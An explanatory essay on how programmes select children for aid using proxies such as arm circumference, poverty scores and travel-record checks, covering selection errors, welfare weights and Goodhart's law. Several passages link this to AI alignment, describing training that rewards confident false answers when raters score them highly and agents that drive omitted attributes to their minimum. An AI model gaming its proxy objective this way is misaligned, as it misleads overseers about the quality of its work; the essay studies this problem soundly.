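# Optimizing a Measurable Proxy When the Goal Is a Child's Wellbeing

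## What stands in for a child's wellbeing, and how selection works

Programmes that help children, whether with food, cash or a weekly benefit, aim to improve children's lives. Nobody can directly measure how well a child's life is going, let alone how it will go in twenty years, and most programmes don't have enough money to help every child who could benefit. So the people who run them choose something they can measure, set a cutoff, and help the children on one side of it. The measured quantity is a proxy for the children's wellbeing. How well a programme achieves its goal depends a good deal on how closely the proxy tracks wellbeing once the programme starts selecting on it.

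### One child, three systems

Suppose a community health worker, who has some basic training and visits families at home, measures the upper arm of an 18-month-old girl in a Pakistani village and gets 113 mm. For children aged 6 to 59 months, a reading under 115 mm indicates severe acute malnutrition. In *‘Simplified Approaches’ in relation to the new WHO Guideline* (2023), UNICEF and WHO accept mid-upper arm circumference (MUAC) as the only body measurement needed to enrol her in treatment, provided that someone also checks her appetite and looks for medical problems. She then gets ready-to-use therapeutic food, a fortified paste or biscuit. The health worker has to weigh her to set the dose. At 150 to 185 kcal per kilogram a day, a girl of 7.6 kg should get roughly 1,140 to 1,410 kcal daily.

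A child's poverty score is based on facts about her household and includes no measurement of her body. Her mother goes to a registration centre, where staff record these facts, and a formula turns them into a score. Scores run from 0 to 100, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. Pakistan's Ministry of Finance, in *Social Protection*, gives the cut-off for the national cash programme, the Benazir Income Support Programme (BISP), as 32, or 37 for a family with a disabled member. If the household scores below the cut-off, the mother receives a quarterly payment, which has been 14,500 rupees since January 2026, according to Nukta's *Pakistan expands BISP coverage*. Families in the programme can also get school stipends. For a child under two, they can get a nutrition grant of 3,000 rupees a quarter for a boy or 3,500 for a girl if the mother brings the child for health checks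 and vaccinations and uses the special food provided. A household that scores 40 is not eligible for the payment, the stipends or the grant.

Britain uses an automated check to find parents who may no longer be eligible for Child Benefit, which is worth £27.05 a week for a first child. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, sends claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compares them with airline passenger records and returns the names of people who seem to have been abroad for 12 weeks or longer. Nobody measures the child or visits the home. In the 2025 rollout, HMRC stopped the payment at once and wrote to the parent for proof of living in the UK, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Since March 2026, parents have had a month to reply before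 the payments stop.

### What the measures are

Anthropometry is measurement of the body. The tape is its cheapest form. WHO (2023) also wants clinics to weigh and measure every child under five who comes for primary care, and to compare the result with growth standards drawn from healthy children. The comparison gives a z-score, which is, near enough,

z = (the child's weight − the median weight of healthy children of her height and sex) ÷ the standard deviation of their weights.

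Suppose healthy girls of her height have a median weight of 9.6 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.8 kg. At 7.6 kg, her z-score is −2.5. Wasting is a weight-for-height z-score under −2, and severe wasting is one under −3, so she is in the moderate group by weight but in the severe group by the tape measurement. Under the rules, a child can qualify by either measurement. Stunting is a height-for-age z-score under −2.

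A proxy means test (PMT) is a formula that predicts a household's consumption or income from traits that an official can easily observe. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017), in *Reaching Poor People*, list typical ones: the size of the household, the sex of its head, what the dwelling is made of, whether there is a radio or a phone. Statisticians get the weight of each trait from a survey in which interviewers did the slow work of measuring what families consume. In the version that Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) assess in *A poor means test*, they run a regression of the form

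log consumption = b₀ + b₁ × (household size) + b₂ × (owns a phone) + … + error,

and then apply the estimated weights to households outside the survey, whose consumption nobody has measured.

An eligibility model uses records the government already holds to give either a yes-or-no answer or a probability that a claimant meets a condition of the benefit. HMRC uses a simple matching rule with a threshold. Other agencies train a statistical model on past cases to rank families by how closely they resemble those that investigators previously found ineligible.

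### From goal to outcome

All three systems follow the same sequence: a goal, a proxy, sometimes a label (the recorded outcome that a statistical model learns to predict), a score, a cut-off, a decision and an outcome for the child.

| Link | Arm tape | Poverty score | Travel-record check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Arm circumference | Consumption as predicted from household traits | Recorded absence from the UK |
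| Label | None | Consumption measured in a sample survey | None for a matching rule; past enquiry results for a trained model |
| Score | Millimetres | A number from 0 to 100 | Weeks away |
| Cut-off | Under 115 mm | 32 or below | 12 weeks |
| Decision | Enrol in treatment | Pay the mother each quarter | Stop the payment and open an enquiry |
| Outcome | Whether she survives and grows | Whether she eats, learns and stays well | Whether the family keeps money it has a right to |

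Some children are left out because their households are never scored. Pakistan can only score households in its national registry, and the World Bank's *Mind the Gap* (2025), based on interviews with 59,456 households, found that about 2.2 million of the poorest 14.5 million households (15%) were missing from it. The registry is meant to find the poor, but it misses them about as often as it misses Pakistani households overall (16%). Nearly half of the unregistered households did not know how to register.

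A programme can measure something accurately even when it is a poor guide to children's wellbeing. Brown and colleagues looked at 30 African countries and found that about three-quarters of undernourished children lived outside the poorest fifth of households. A programme that selected the poorest fifth would therefore miss most of these children, even if it measured household wealth perfectly. The travel check is even further from wellbeing. It uses absence from the country as a proxy for having given up residence, which is a legal condition of the benefit.

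The proxy can also be inaccurate even as a record of what it directly measures. Passenger records show who meant to travel, so a parent who cancels a flight may still appear to have left. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, over the land border, appeared never to have returned. Travel data also caused problems in Pakistan, where a 2019 review removed 820,165 people from the cash programme. Newsweek Pakistan reported that 153,302 of them were removed because they had gone abroad once. Critics objected that poor Pakistanis quite commonly go on pilgrimage, often as a gift from relatives.

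Labels introduce a less visible kind of error. The consumption figure behind a poverty score covers the whole household and doesn't show how the family divides its food, so a formula could predict that figure perfectly without indicating whether a particular girl eats. In eligibility models, the error can come from how agencies record cases. HMRC ended payments to parents who did not reply to its letters. If an agency records such cases as "ineligible" and trains a model on them, the model learns in part to identify people who do not answer letters.

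The score is subject to ordinary prediction error, which in a proxy means test (PMT) tends to make the very poorest look better off than they are. The cut-off is a different kind of problem, because no measurement determines where it should go. In June 2026, the minister responsible for Pakistan's Benazir Income Support Programme (BISP) said that the threshold in the province of Balochistan had risen from 32 to 60 (Press Information Department, *Federal Minister Syed Imran Ahmed Shah Addresses National Assembly*, 2026). A family there with a score of 45 would become eligible even though neither its life nor its score had changed.

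The same flag can lead to quite different treatment, depending on how people act on it. During HMRC's 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs of a job in the UK. That check alone cleared 12% of the matches before any parent heard about it. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC moved the check to the end of the process, after the payment had stopped.

Programmes observe the last link, from decision to outcome, least. The girl's family may share her therapeutic food among her brothers and sisters. She may also recover and relapse, which is why WHO recommends periodic monitoring after treatment for severe wasting. Recovery is itself measured with the same instruments. WHO defines anthropometric recovery as a weight-for-height z-score of at least −2 and a mid-upper-arm circumference of at least 125 mm on two consecutive visits. A high recovery rate therefore shows that the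 proxy improved, which is good evidence about a child's body in that month but much weaker evidence about the rest of her life.

### Two errors and their denominators

A selection rule can make two kinds of error. Exclusion error is the share of those in need whom the rule leaves out. Inclusion error is the share of those selected who are not in need. The two percentages have different denominators, which causes confusion.

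Imagine 1,000 children, of whom 200 are in need, and a programme with 200 places. The staff rank the children by a score and take the top 200, and 110 of these turn out to be in need. The programme has missed 90 of the 200 children in need, an exclusion error of 45%. It has also given 90 of its 200 places to children who are not in need, an inclusion error of 45%. The match is no coincidence. Write N for the number in need, K for the number of places and H for the children in need who get one:

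exclusion error = (N − H) ÷ N, inclusion error = (K − H) ÷ K.

When K equals N, the two error rates are equal whatever H is, so reporting both adds no information. A lottery for the 200 places would reach about 40 children in need, with both error rates at 80%. The score is much better than chance but still misses nearly half of the children in need.

Suppose the programme doubles its places to 400 by going further down the same ranking, and the next 200 children include 50 of the 90 it missed.

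| Places | In need, selected | In need, left out | Selected, not in need | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 110 | 90 | 90 | 45% | 45% |
| 400 | 160 | 40 | 240 | 20% | 60% |

Exclusion error has more than halved and inclusion error has risen by a third, although the score is as accurate as before. Part of the rise was unavoidable, because with 400 places and 200 children in need, even a perfect score would give half the places to children who are not in need. Anyone comparing two programmes by their errors therefore needs to know how many places each had. Which error matters more depends on what a missed child loses and what it costs to give a place to a child who is not in need, and error rates don't measure either.

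Some published studies instead define inclusion error as the share of those *not* in need whom the rule selects. In the example with 200 places, that is 90 out of 800, or 11%, for the same selection that gave 45% above. Sometimes the wording doesn't make clear which definition applies. Brown and colleagues write that a PMT on average classes 80% of poor households as nonpoor, and 40% of nonpoor households as poor. Taken literally, with the poorest fifth as the poor, this means that out of 1,000 households the test selects 40 poor ones and 320 others. Picking 360 households at random would reach 72 poor ones, so the test would do worse than chance. Yet they also find that a PMT can usually cut inclusion error by at least half. The 40% is therefore almost certainly the share of selected households that are nonpoor. On that reading, the test picks 40 poor households and about 27 others, and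 40% is half of the 80% that a random draw would produce.

The British travel check's headline number has the same problem. HMRC found 61% of its pilot cases ineligible, counting only the enquiries it opened. The National Audit Office also counted the matches that the payroll check had already cleared, and got 54%. On the auditors' basis, the figure for the 2025 rollout is 38%. The like-for-like fall is therefore 16 percentage points, rather than the 23 you get by comparing 38% with HMRC's 61%.

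### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. Takeda and Ueda quote him as writing that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

A poverty score relies on a statistical regularity, the link between what a household owns and what it consumes. Statisticians found that link in a survey, where families had little to gain or lose by saying they owned a phone. The programme then pays families according to their answers to the same questions. From that point on, the link can weaken in several ways, some of which require no dishonesty or change in behaviour.

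Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, study this problem because training also substitutes a measurable proxy for the real goal. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system in whatever direction raises a number. The designers may want true and useful answers, but they can't compute truth or usefulness in general, so they choose a number they can compute, such as the share of automatic tests that a program passes or the rating that a human judge gives to an answer. Since human ratings are slow and expensive, designers often train a second model to predict them. That model is built much like a PMT: its makers fit it to a sample for which someone collected the label, then rely on it where nobody did. If judges tend to rate a confident false answer as highly as a true one, training will encourage both. A benefits office ranks a household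 once, but training adjusts the system many times using the same number, so even a small gap between that number and what the designers want has many chances to grow.

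## Stating the goal before choosing a measure

Unless a programme states its goal, nobody can judge how far a proxy has drifted from that goal. "Improve children's lives" is too vague to use because it leaves open whether to prioritise the worst-off child or the child who would gain most, whether to count children or households, how much next month matters compared with adulthood, and which parts of a life count. If the designer doesn't answer these questions before picking a proxy, the choice of proxy will answer them by default, because any proxy favours some children over others.

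### Need or benefit

Suppose a programme has one place left, and two children could take it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that someone can score, from 0 to 100, how well each child's next few years will go.

| Child | Score without help | Score with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Bilal | 50 | 70 | 20 |

The place would raise Zara's score from 20 to 30, or Bilal's from 50 to 70. Zara is worse off, but Bilal would gain twice as much. Who should get the place depends on the welfare function, a formula for how much each possible outcome for each person counts. The simplest one adds up the scores. Helping Bilal adds 20 and helping Zara adds 10, so Bilal gets the place. Another adds up the logarithms of the scores, so that a point counts for more when a child has fewer of them. Helping Zara then adds ln 30 − ln 20 = 0.41 and helping Bilal adds ln 70 − ln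 50 = 0.34, so Zara gets the place.

The logarithmic function doesn't always favour the worse-off child. If help took Bilal to 80, his gain would be 0.47 and both functions would choose him. A rule that always chooses the child with the lowest score would still choose Zara, even if help would move her only from 20 to 21 and would move Bilal from 50 to 100. That rule makes sense only for a designer who believes that everyone gains about equally from help or that the worst-off child has absolute priority.

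*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the poorest really do gain less, using data from rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave poor households there about $1,000 each, or three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending. According to the working-paper version (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022), the researchers chose at random which of 653 villages would get the money, and every household with a thatched roof in those villages was eligible. They analysed 4,749 eligible households, which interviewers had surveyed between 9 and 31 months after the scheduled start of payments.

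The researchers used machine learning and 16 household traits, of the kind used in a proxy means test, to predict how much each household would consume per person without the money and how much the money would raise its total consumption. They excluded each household's own result from the model that classified it. They then split the households in half by predicted deprivation, and in half again by predicted gain.

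Without the transfer, the most deprived half of households consumed 45% less per person than the half with the largest predicted gains. But the transfer raised consumption 64% more in the high-gain half than in the most deprived half. Only 26% of the most deprived half were also in the high-gain half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

To decide which households a planner should choose, the researchers used the welfare function

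W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) ÷ α,

where y is consumption per person and α sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When α is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. The table shows whom a planner with enough money for half the households would pick. The second column compares two people whose yearly consumption differs by $400, roughly the gap between the two groups.

| α | Value of a dollar to the poorer person, relative to the richer | Chosen households that are in the most deprived half | Chosen households that are in the high-gain half |
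|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | about 400 | 96% | 29% |

Experimenters in Nairobi had estimated an α of about 0.001 from people's choices between gambles. At that level, nearly half the chosen households come from outside the most deprived half. This use of risk attitudes is disputable, because a person's caution with her own money is weak evidence of how much priority she thinks the poorest should get. Choosing almost entirely by deprivation requires an α nearer 0.0075, at which a dollar is worth 20 times as much to the poorer person. Haushofer and colleagues therefore conclude that selecting on deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". In the 2022 version, they had made the stronger claim that it was generally unattractive even to a highly redistributive planner.

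The Kenyan trade-off is also less certain than the 64% suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in gains includes zero for household assets, and in two of the robustness checks it includes zero for consumption as well. Haushofer and colleagues cite a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no trade-off.

Benefit is also harder to measure than need. An interviewer can record what a household consumes, but nobody can observe what it would have consumed without the money. When the researchers predicted the gains with ordinary regression, the predicted gain for the group it picked was more than double the real one. Predicted benefit is another proxy, and a designer who ranks families by it will tend to pick those whose gains the model overestimated.

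Choosing recipients by how much they are likely to gain also raises a moral worry. Widows and households with few working-age adults seemed to gain less from the cash, so such a programme would exclude people whom others already overlook. A small gain from one grant doesn't justify giving these households nothing, and Haushofer and colleagues suggest that they may need longer support or a different kind of help.

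### The child or the household

All these figures are about households. In Kenya, the most deprived half averaged 1.3 children per household and the high-gain half averaged 3.8. Over a third of the most deprived were widows, and many of the household heads were old. A children's programme that put the poorest households first would therefore have reached about a third as many children per grant as one that followed the predicted gains. But every household got the same sum, so each child in a large family had a smaller share.

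The unit also affects which families seem to gain. Haushofer and colleagues built a food-security index from questions such as how many days in the past week children had skipped meals or gone to bed hungry. The most deprived households gained about as much on this index as the high-gain group, but the high-gain group gained nearly twice as much in total household food consumption. The researchers prefer the total because a fixed grant spread over more people will always look smaller per head. For a programme whose goal is that no child goes to bed hungry, the index seems more relevant.

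The Kenyan data, like a poverty score, don't show how a family divides its food, so the researchers' welfare function assigns every member an equal share of the household's consumption. It treats a girl who eats last as if she consumed as much as her father. If the goal is her wellbeing, someone has to measure her individually, because household poverty is a poor guide to which children are undernourished.

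A programme can set a goal for individual children even if it pays households. A cash programme can't pay an 18-month-old, and it may have good reasons to assess and pay households. But its designers should then say that they are using household consumption as a proxy for what reaches the child, and check occasionally whether the two match.

### This month or the next twenty years

The Kenyan analysis averaged outcomes over 21 months, weighted every period equally and left out anything later. That is reasonable for a study of consumption, but in a children's programme the same formula would give no weight to whether a two-year-old can read at age ten.

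Extending the horizon also requires choosing a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. A benefit twenty years away counts for 55% of the same benefit today at a rate of 3% a year, but 15% at a rate of 10%. A designer comparing therapeutic food with an early-learning programme could reverse the answer by changing only this rate.

The two programmes also produce different kinds of benefit. If a budget could either prevent two deaths this year or raise the development of 400 toddlers by a fifth of a standard deviation, anyone indifferent between the two would be treating 200 such gains as equal to one life. Many people are uncomfortable making that comparison, but a ministry makes it implicitly when it funds one programme over the other. Survival has a strong claim to come first, since a child who dies gets none of the later benefits. But it should not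 necessarily take the whole budget, because most children in a poor district are not about to die and may still lose a lot from a bad start.

Measuring arm circumference with a tape suits a programme that puts children's survival first. Using it to judge a programme meant to support children's development would favour whatever adds fat or muscle quickly.

### Which parts of a life count

A designer who cares about development can measure it fairly directly. In 2023, WHO released the Global Scales for Early Development (GSED), a test for children up to three. *Adaptation and Implementation of the Global Scales for Early Development (GSED) Tool* describes how the test's developers started with 2,211 items from 18 existing tests, with data on 66,075 children in 32 countries. They kept the items that performed best and validated the resulting test in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Tanzania. Scores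 correlated above 0.88 with the Bayley-III, an established developmental test.

*Validation of the Global Scale for Early Development (GSED)* describes two forms of the scale. In the short form, a caregiver answers 137 questions. In the long form, which has 155 items, a trained assessor asks the child to do things. Each form covers thinking, movement, language, and social and emotional development, and produces one number, the D-score. Older children score higher, so researchers convert the D-score into a z-score for age, much as they do with height. *Do Playful Parenting Programs Implemented at Scale Improve Caregiver Practices* uses this z-score to compare children whose families were in parenting programmes with children whose families were not.

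The assessment's makers intended it for this kind of use, judging programmes and populations. It would be an expensive way to decide which child gets a place. According to *Bahir Dar Child Development Cross-Sectional Study, Ethiopia*, the assessment takes about an hour, and the team had to translate and adapt it, get WHO's approval for the changes and train local nurses. A programme could still test a few hundred children a year to check whether its cheaper proxy is selecting the right ones.

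The D-score records what a child can do, so a toddler could score well and still be hungry, in pain or afraid of someone at home. It also stops at age three, and where it depends on a caregiver's report, it reflects the caregiver's view of the child. UNICEF's Multiple Overlapping Deprivation Analysis is broader. It counts how many deprivations each child suffers at once, in areas such as nutrition, health, water and schooling. But a simple count is also a welfare function, because it treats a year without school as exactly as bad as a year without safe water. Neither instrument measures whether children enjoy their lives. Older children can answer that themselves, but an adult has to guess for a one-year-old.

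### Recovering the values in an existing rule

Many programmes have a rule but no written statement of the values behind it. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) infers those values from the rule. It studies PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households about $20 a month on average if the children went to school and had regular health checks. Officials ranked households by a poverty score.

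The ranking alone doesn't show what the programme valued. A rule that favours poor families may give their welfare extra weight, or it may weigh everyone equally if poor families gain more from the money. It could even give extra weight to the rich, if the poor gain so much more that they still come first. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how much each group gains.

So the researchers first estimated the gains. PROGRESA had started in 320 randomly chosen villages and left another 186 until later, which let them compare similar families with and without the money. They used the comparison to predict how much the programme would change each household's consumption, its young children's sick days and its older children's missed school days.

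Next, they supposed that the score had ranked households by

priority = w × (b₁ × consumption gain + b₂ × change in sick days + b₃ × change in missed school days + a) + error.

Here w is the household's weight, which depends on traits such as income and size. Each b is the weight on an outcome, and a is the value of giving the money regardless of its effects. A computer then searched for the weights that made the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely. Roughly, the b's come from comparing households that have similar traits but different expected gains, while w comes from comparing those that expect similar gains but differ in their traits.

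This method only works if some traits predict gains without affecting how much anyone cares about the household. Björkegren and colleagues used fine details of household composition as these traits, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If PROGRESA's designers cared about those details for their own sake, the method would give a wrong estimate of their values.

The table gives the results as logarithms, where zero means the trait makes no difference. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of Mexican residents.

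| Trait | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied welfare weight | Weight stated by residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.071 |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.065 |

In the first row, the implied weight on indigenous households is about a sixth lower than that on other households, even though the score ranked them well ahead. They gained so much more from the money that equal weights would have put them further ahead still. In the last row, −0.727 means that a household whose head had finished middle school counted for about half as much as one whose head had not.

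The implied weights on outcomes were 6.07 for log consumption, −0.48 for each missed school day and −0.05 for each sick day, against 1 for giving the money at all. Health and schooling together therefore made up under 1% of the programme's value, although its official documents stressed both. But parents influence all three outcomes, so each weight measures how much *more* the rule valued an outcome than parents did. A weight near zero is what we would expect if the rule left that outcome to parents. The main departure from parents' priorities is the large weight on consumption. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) suggests one possible reason, which is that designers may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children.

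The method recovers values that fit the rule, but the people who wrote the rule may have held different ones. Officials had built the score to predict which households were poor by income, and perhaps nobody thought about how much a sick day mattered relative to other outcomes. The officials may also have been wrong about who would gain. The audit leaves out any outcome that the researchers did not include, such as a child's safety.

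The same model can also turn a planner's values into a ranking of families, and the goal of helping children is compatible with more than one ranking. Björkegren and colleagues found that a planner who cared only about school attendance would favour smaller families with higher incomes, and could expect missed school to fall from 0.169 to 0.146 days per child a month. A planner who cared only about consumption would favour poorer families and, very strongly, indigenous ones.

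### Asking people for their priorities

If designers don't want to choose the weights themselves, they can ask the public. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes surveys that informed the moral weights of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities by their cost-effectiveness. After the first large survey in 2019, many decision-makers at GiveWell wondered whether the answers showed real preferences or confusion about the questions. The researchers also could not work out from some questions how much of one outcome people would trade for another. For example, when the alternative was having no access to contraception, almost nobody switched their choice, whatever the other option offered.

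*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes learning the priorities with a model. Participants work through 27 dilemmas about scarce aid, and the model represents their choices with eight sets of weights on seven ethical criteria, mixed according to each participant's background. Using several sets avoids a problem that also affects AI systems trained on human ratings. When people judge from different circumstances that the model can't see, fitting a single score blends their views and can rank an option that harms a minority highest.

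Moral judgement has no answer key, so Nowak tested his model on an invented population whose preferences he knew. He generated 5.6 million sessions from it and checked whether the model recovered those preferences. The model passed all sixteen checks. This is good evidence that the software works on people like the invented ones, but the model has not yet been trained on real people, so it contains no information about what people actually value. Nowak also acknowledges that dividing a choice into seven criteria is itself a moral decision. He is withholding the names of the criteria until 2030 so that they don't influence participants, so nobody outside the project can dispute them yet.

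### Is wellbeing too contested to write down?

Some people would object to this exercise. Philosophers have not agreed on what makes a life go well, and parents, officials and donors won't agree either. A formula with weights makes one group's opinion look like a measurement. But people with quite different ideas about the good life can all accept that a child whose arm circumference is below 115 mm needs food. On this view, the proxy lets them act together without first settling their disagreement.

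That argument is good in an emergency, when people can run a feeding programme without a theory of childhood. It is weaker when places are scarce and the candidates differ. People can agree that Zara and Bilal both need help and still not know who should get the last place. Someone's rule will decide, and the lowest-score rule implies a more extreme view than either of the formulas above. PROGRESA's score implied a judgment about indigenous families, whether or not anyone in the ministry held it. Leaving the weights unwritten mainly makes it harder for the affected families to learn what the weights are and object to them.

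The reply shows that a programme can't avoid choosing weights, but it gives no reason to trust any particular set, and a bad formula with official backing could do more damage than a rule everyone knows is rough. Designers can reduce that risk by writing down several welfare functions that reasonable people hold and running the selection under each. Some children will get a place under all of them. If help would raise Bilal's score to 80, those who add scores and those who add logarithms can agree to give him the place, and they only need to argue about the children on whom their formulas differ.

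## Why selecting on a proxy separates it from the goal

Suppose a programme's designers find a score that tracks their goal fairly well in a survey of all kinds of households. The programme then uses that score to rank households and helps only those at one end. Among those households, the score is usually a worse guide to need than it was in the survey. It can get worse still once the programme starts spending money and people notice how it chooses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four kinds.

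| Kind | What goes wrong | In a children's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score | The households that look poorest include some whose earnings the interviewer missed |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the old relationship does not hold | A formula based on families in houses gives a bad estimate for a family living in a tent after a flood |
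| Causal | The programme's own action breaks the link | A ministry hands out phones because better-off families own them, and poverty scores improve although no child eats more |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the rule | A father hides the family's motorbike before the interviewer arrives |

Selecting by a cut-off on the proxy is enough to cause regressional and extremal failure. Extremal failure can happen because the formula relating the proxy to the goal is too simple, such as a straight line that fits well in the middle of the data and badly at the ends. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes beyond some point.

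Causal failure occurs only when the programme changes something in the world. In the crudest case, handing out phones, the ministry changes the measured trait directly. A programme could also change something on the path from the goal to the measure. Illness reduces a child's appetite, which lowers her weight, so a drug that stimulated appetite would raise her weight without treating the illness. Or the programme could change a cause that the goal and the measure share. If dirty water reduces both weight and learning, bringing clean water to every village removes one reason why underweight children tend to be behind at school. The same change that makes the children better off therefore makes weight a worse guide to their learning.

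### Why children are less needy than their scores suggest

Regressional failure affects every imperfect score. Suppose that a higher score means greater apparent need, and that need and score each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.6, a child with a score of 2 has an expected need of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Likewise, any group that a programme picks by score has a mean need of 0.6 times its mean score.

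If the programme selects a share p of the children, namely those with scores above a cut-off c, then

mean need of the selected children = r × φ(c) ÷ p,

where r is the correlation and φ(c) = e^(−c²/2) ÷ √(2π) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. For the top 20%, c is 0.84 and φ(c) is 0.280. The mean score is therefore 0.280 ÷ 0.20 = 1.40, and the mean need is 0.6 × 1.40 = 0.84. The last column of the table gives the correlation between score and need among the selected children only.

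| Share selected | Mean score | Mean need | Gap | Correlation among the selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.24 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.07 | 0.23 |

The gap between mean score and mean need widens as the programme becomes more selective, but mean need rises too, so a stricter cut-off still finds needier children. Treating the scores as direct measures of need would overestimate the top 5%'s mean need at 2.06.

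*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this failure to choosing basketball players by height alone. It treats it as the easiest of the four failures to correct, because statisticians know how to shrink an estimate towards the average. The inflated predictions of gain in the Kenyan cash study were an example of this failure.

Multiplying every score by 0.6 fixes the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help any child the programme missed. At a correlation of 0.6, the top 20% by score includes only about half of the neediest 20%, and the top 5% includes about three in ten of the neediest 5%. To find the needy children it missed, the programme needs new information about them.

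It's debatable whether this counts as Goodhart's law, because drawing a cut-off doesn't change the underlying relationship between score and need. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "benign" for the pattern in which, as the cut-off rises, the correlation between score and goal among those selected falls towards zero while the goal keeps improving. They prove that with normal distributions this can happen even when the error is correlated with the goal, under a condition on how much each varies.

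### Rare, large errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never huge, but records can contain much larger ones. A clerk might skip a page of the form, so that a comfortable household appears to own nothing. Among 10,000 households, faults like this might give 50 the highest possible score, whatever their real need, while the correlation for the rest is still 0.6.

| Households selected | Mean need without the faults | Mean need with the faults |
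|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 1.74 | 0 |

Being more selective helps up to a point and then does harm. With 2,000 places, the faults hardly matter. With 100 places, half go to faulty records. With 50, all of them do, and the programme does no better than a lottery.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove results of this kind for several distributions. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and study what happens to G as the threshold for M rises. This depends mostly on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a heavy tail, very large errors stay fairly common.

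Suppose true need lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of the error. A child passes a threshold m if her need g plus the error exceeds m. If the errors are exponential and m is above 1, she passes with probability e^(−λ(m − g)), where λ sets how fast the tail shrinks. A child with a need of 1 is then e^λ times as likely to pass as a child with a need of 0, whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold further removes the same proportion of children at every level of need, so the average need of those who remain does not rise.

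Power-law errors have a heavier tail, with the probability of an error larger than x proportional to x^(−k). At a threshold of m, the needier child's advantage is therefore (m ÷ (m − 1))^k. With k = 2.5, she is 5.7 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 2, but only 1.27 times as likely at 11 and 1.03 times at 101. Almost everyone who passes a very high threshold does so because of a large error, and large errors are as common among children with little need as among those with a lot. So the average need among those who pass first rises with the threshold and then falls back to what a random draw would give.

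Selection does worse than a random draw only if large errors are more common among people who need less help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another in which it falls to its minimum. A poverty score could behave a little like this if the households with the largest hidden incomes were comfortable, such as those with a relative sending money from abroad.

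El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a formula for how selective a programme can safely be, but it is not much help to a ministry choosing a cut-off. They suggest that, with heavy-tailed errors, selecting a share of candidates smaller than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive, where r is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. That share is about half when r is 0.9 and 14% when r is 0.99. But their reasoning assumes small errors, and when r is 0.6 the formula gives a meaningless 133%. The threshold also depends on how need is distributed. In another of their examples, where need has a heavy tail too, selection becomes harmful only when it is as strict as one in four million. If need has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter.

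In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) build on these proofs. They argue that nobody can write down the full goal of a general-purpose AI system as a formula, so nobody can know the tail of the error or predict when further optimization will start to do harm. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization from the start. They also think the harmful case is a plausible default, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. This second claim seems weaker, because not knowing how heavy the tail is doesn't show that it is heavy, and any support from the proofs is limited because, as the paper acknowledges, they cover only specific distributions.

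A children's programme can check its proxy more easily than an AI developer can, because it can visit a sample of the households near the top of its ranking and see how many are in need. If the highest-scoring 1% were less needy than the next 4%, that would suggest the scores contain rare, large errors.

### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate measure can cause trouble if it covers only part of the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a simple model. A person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives an agent an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps increasing that objective as far as it can.

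Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

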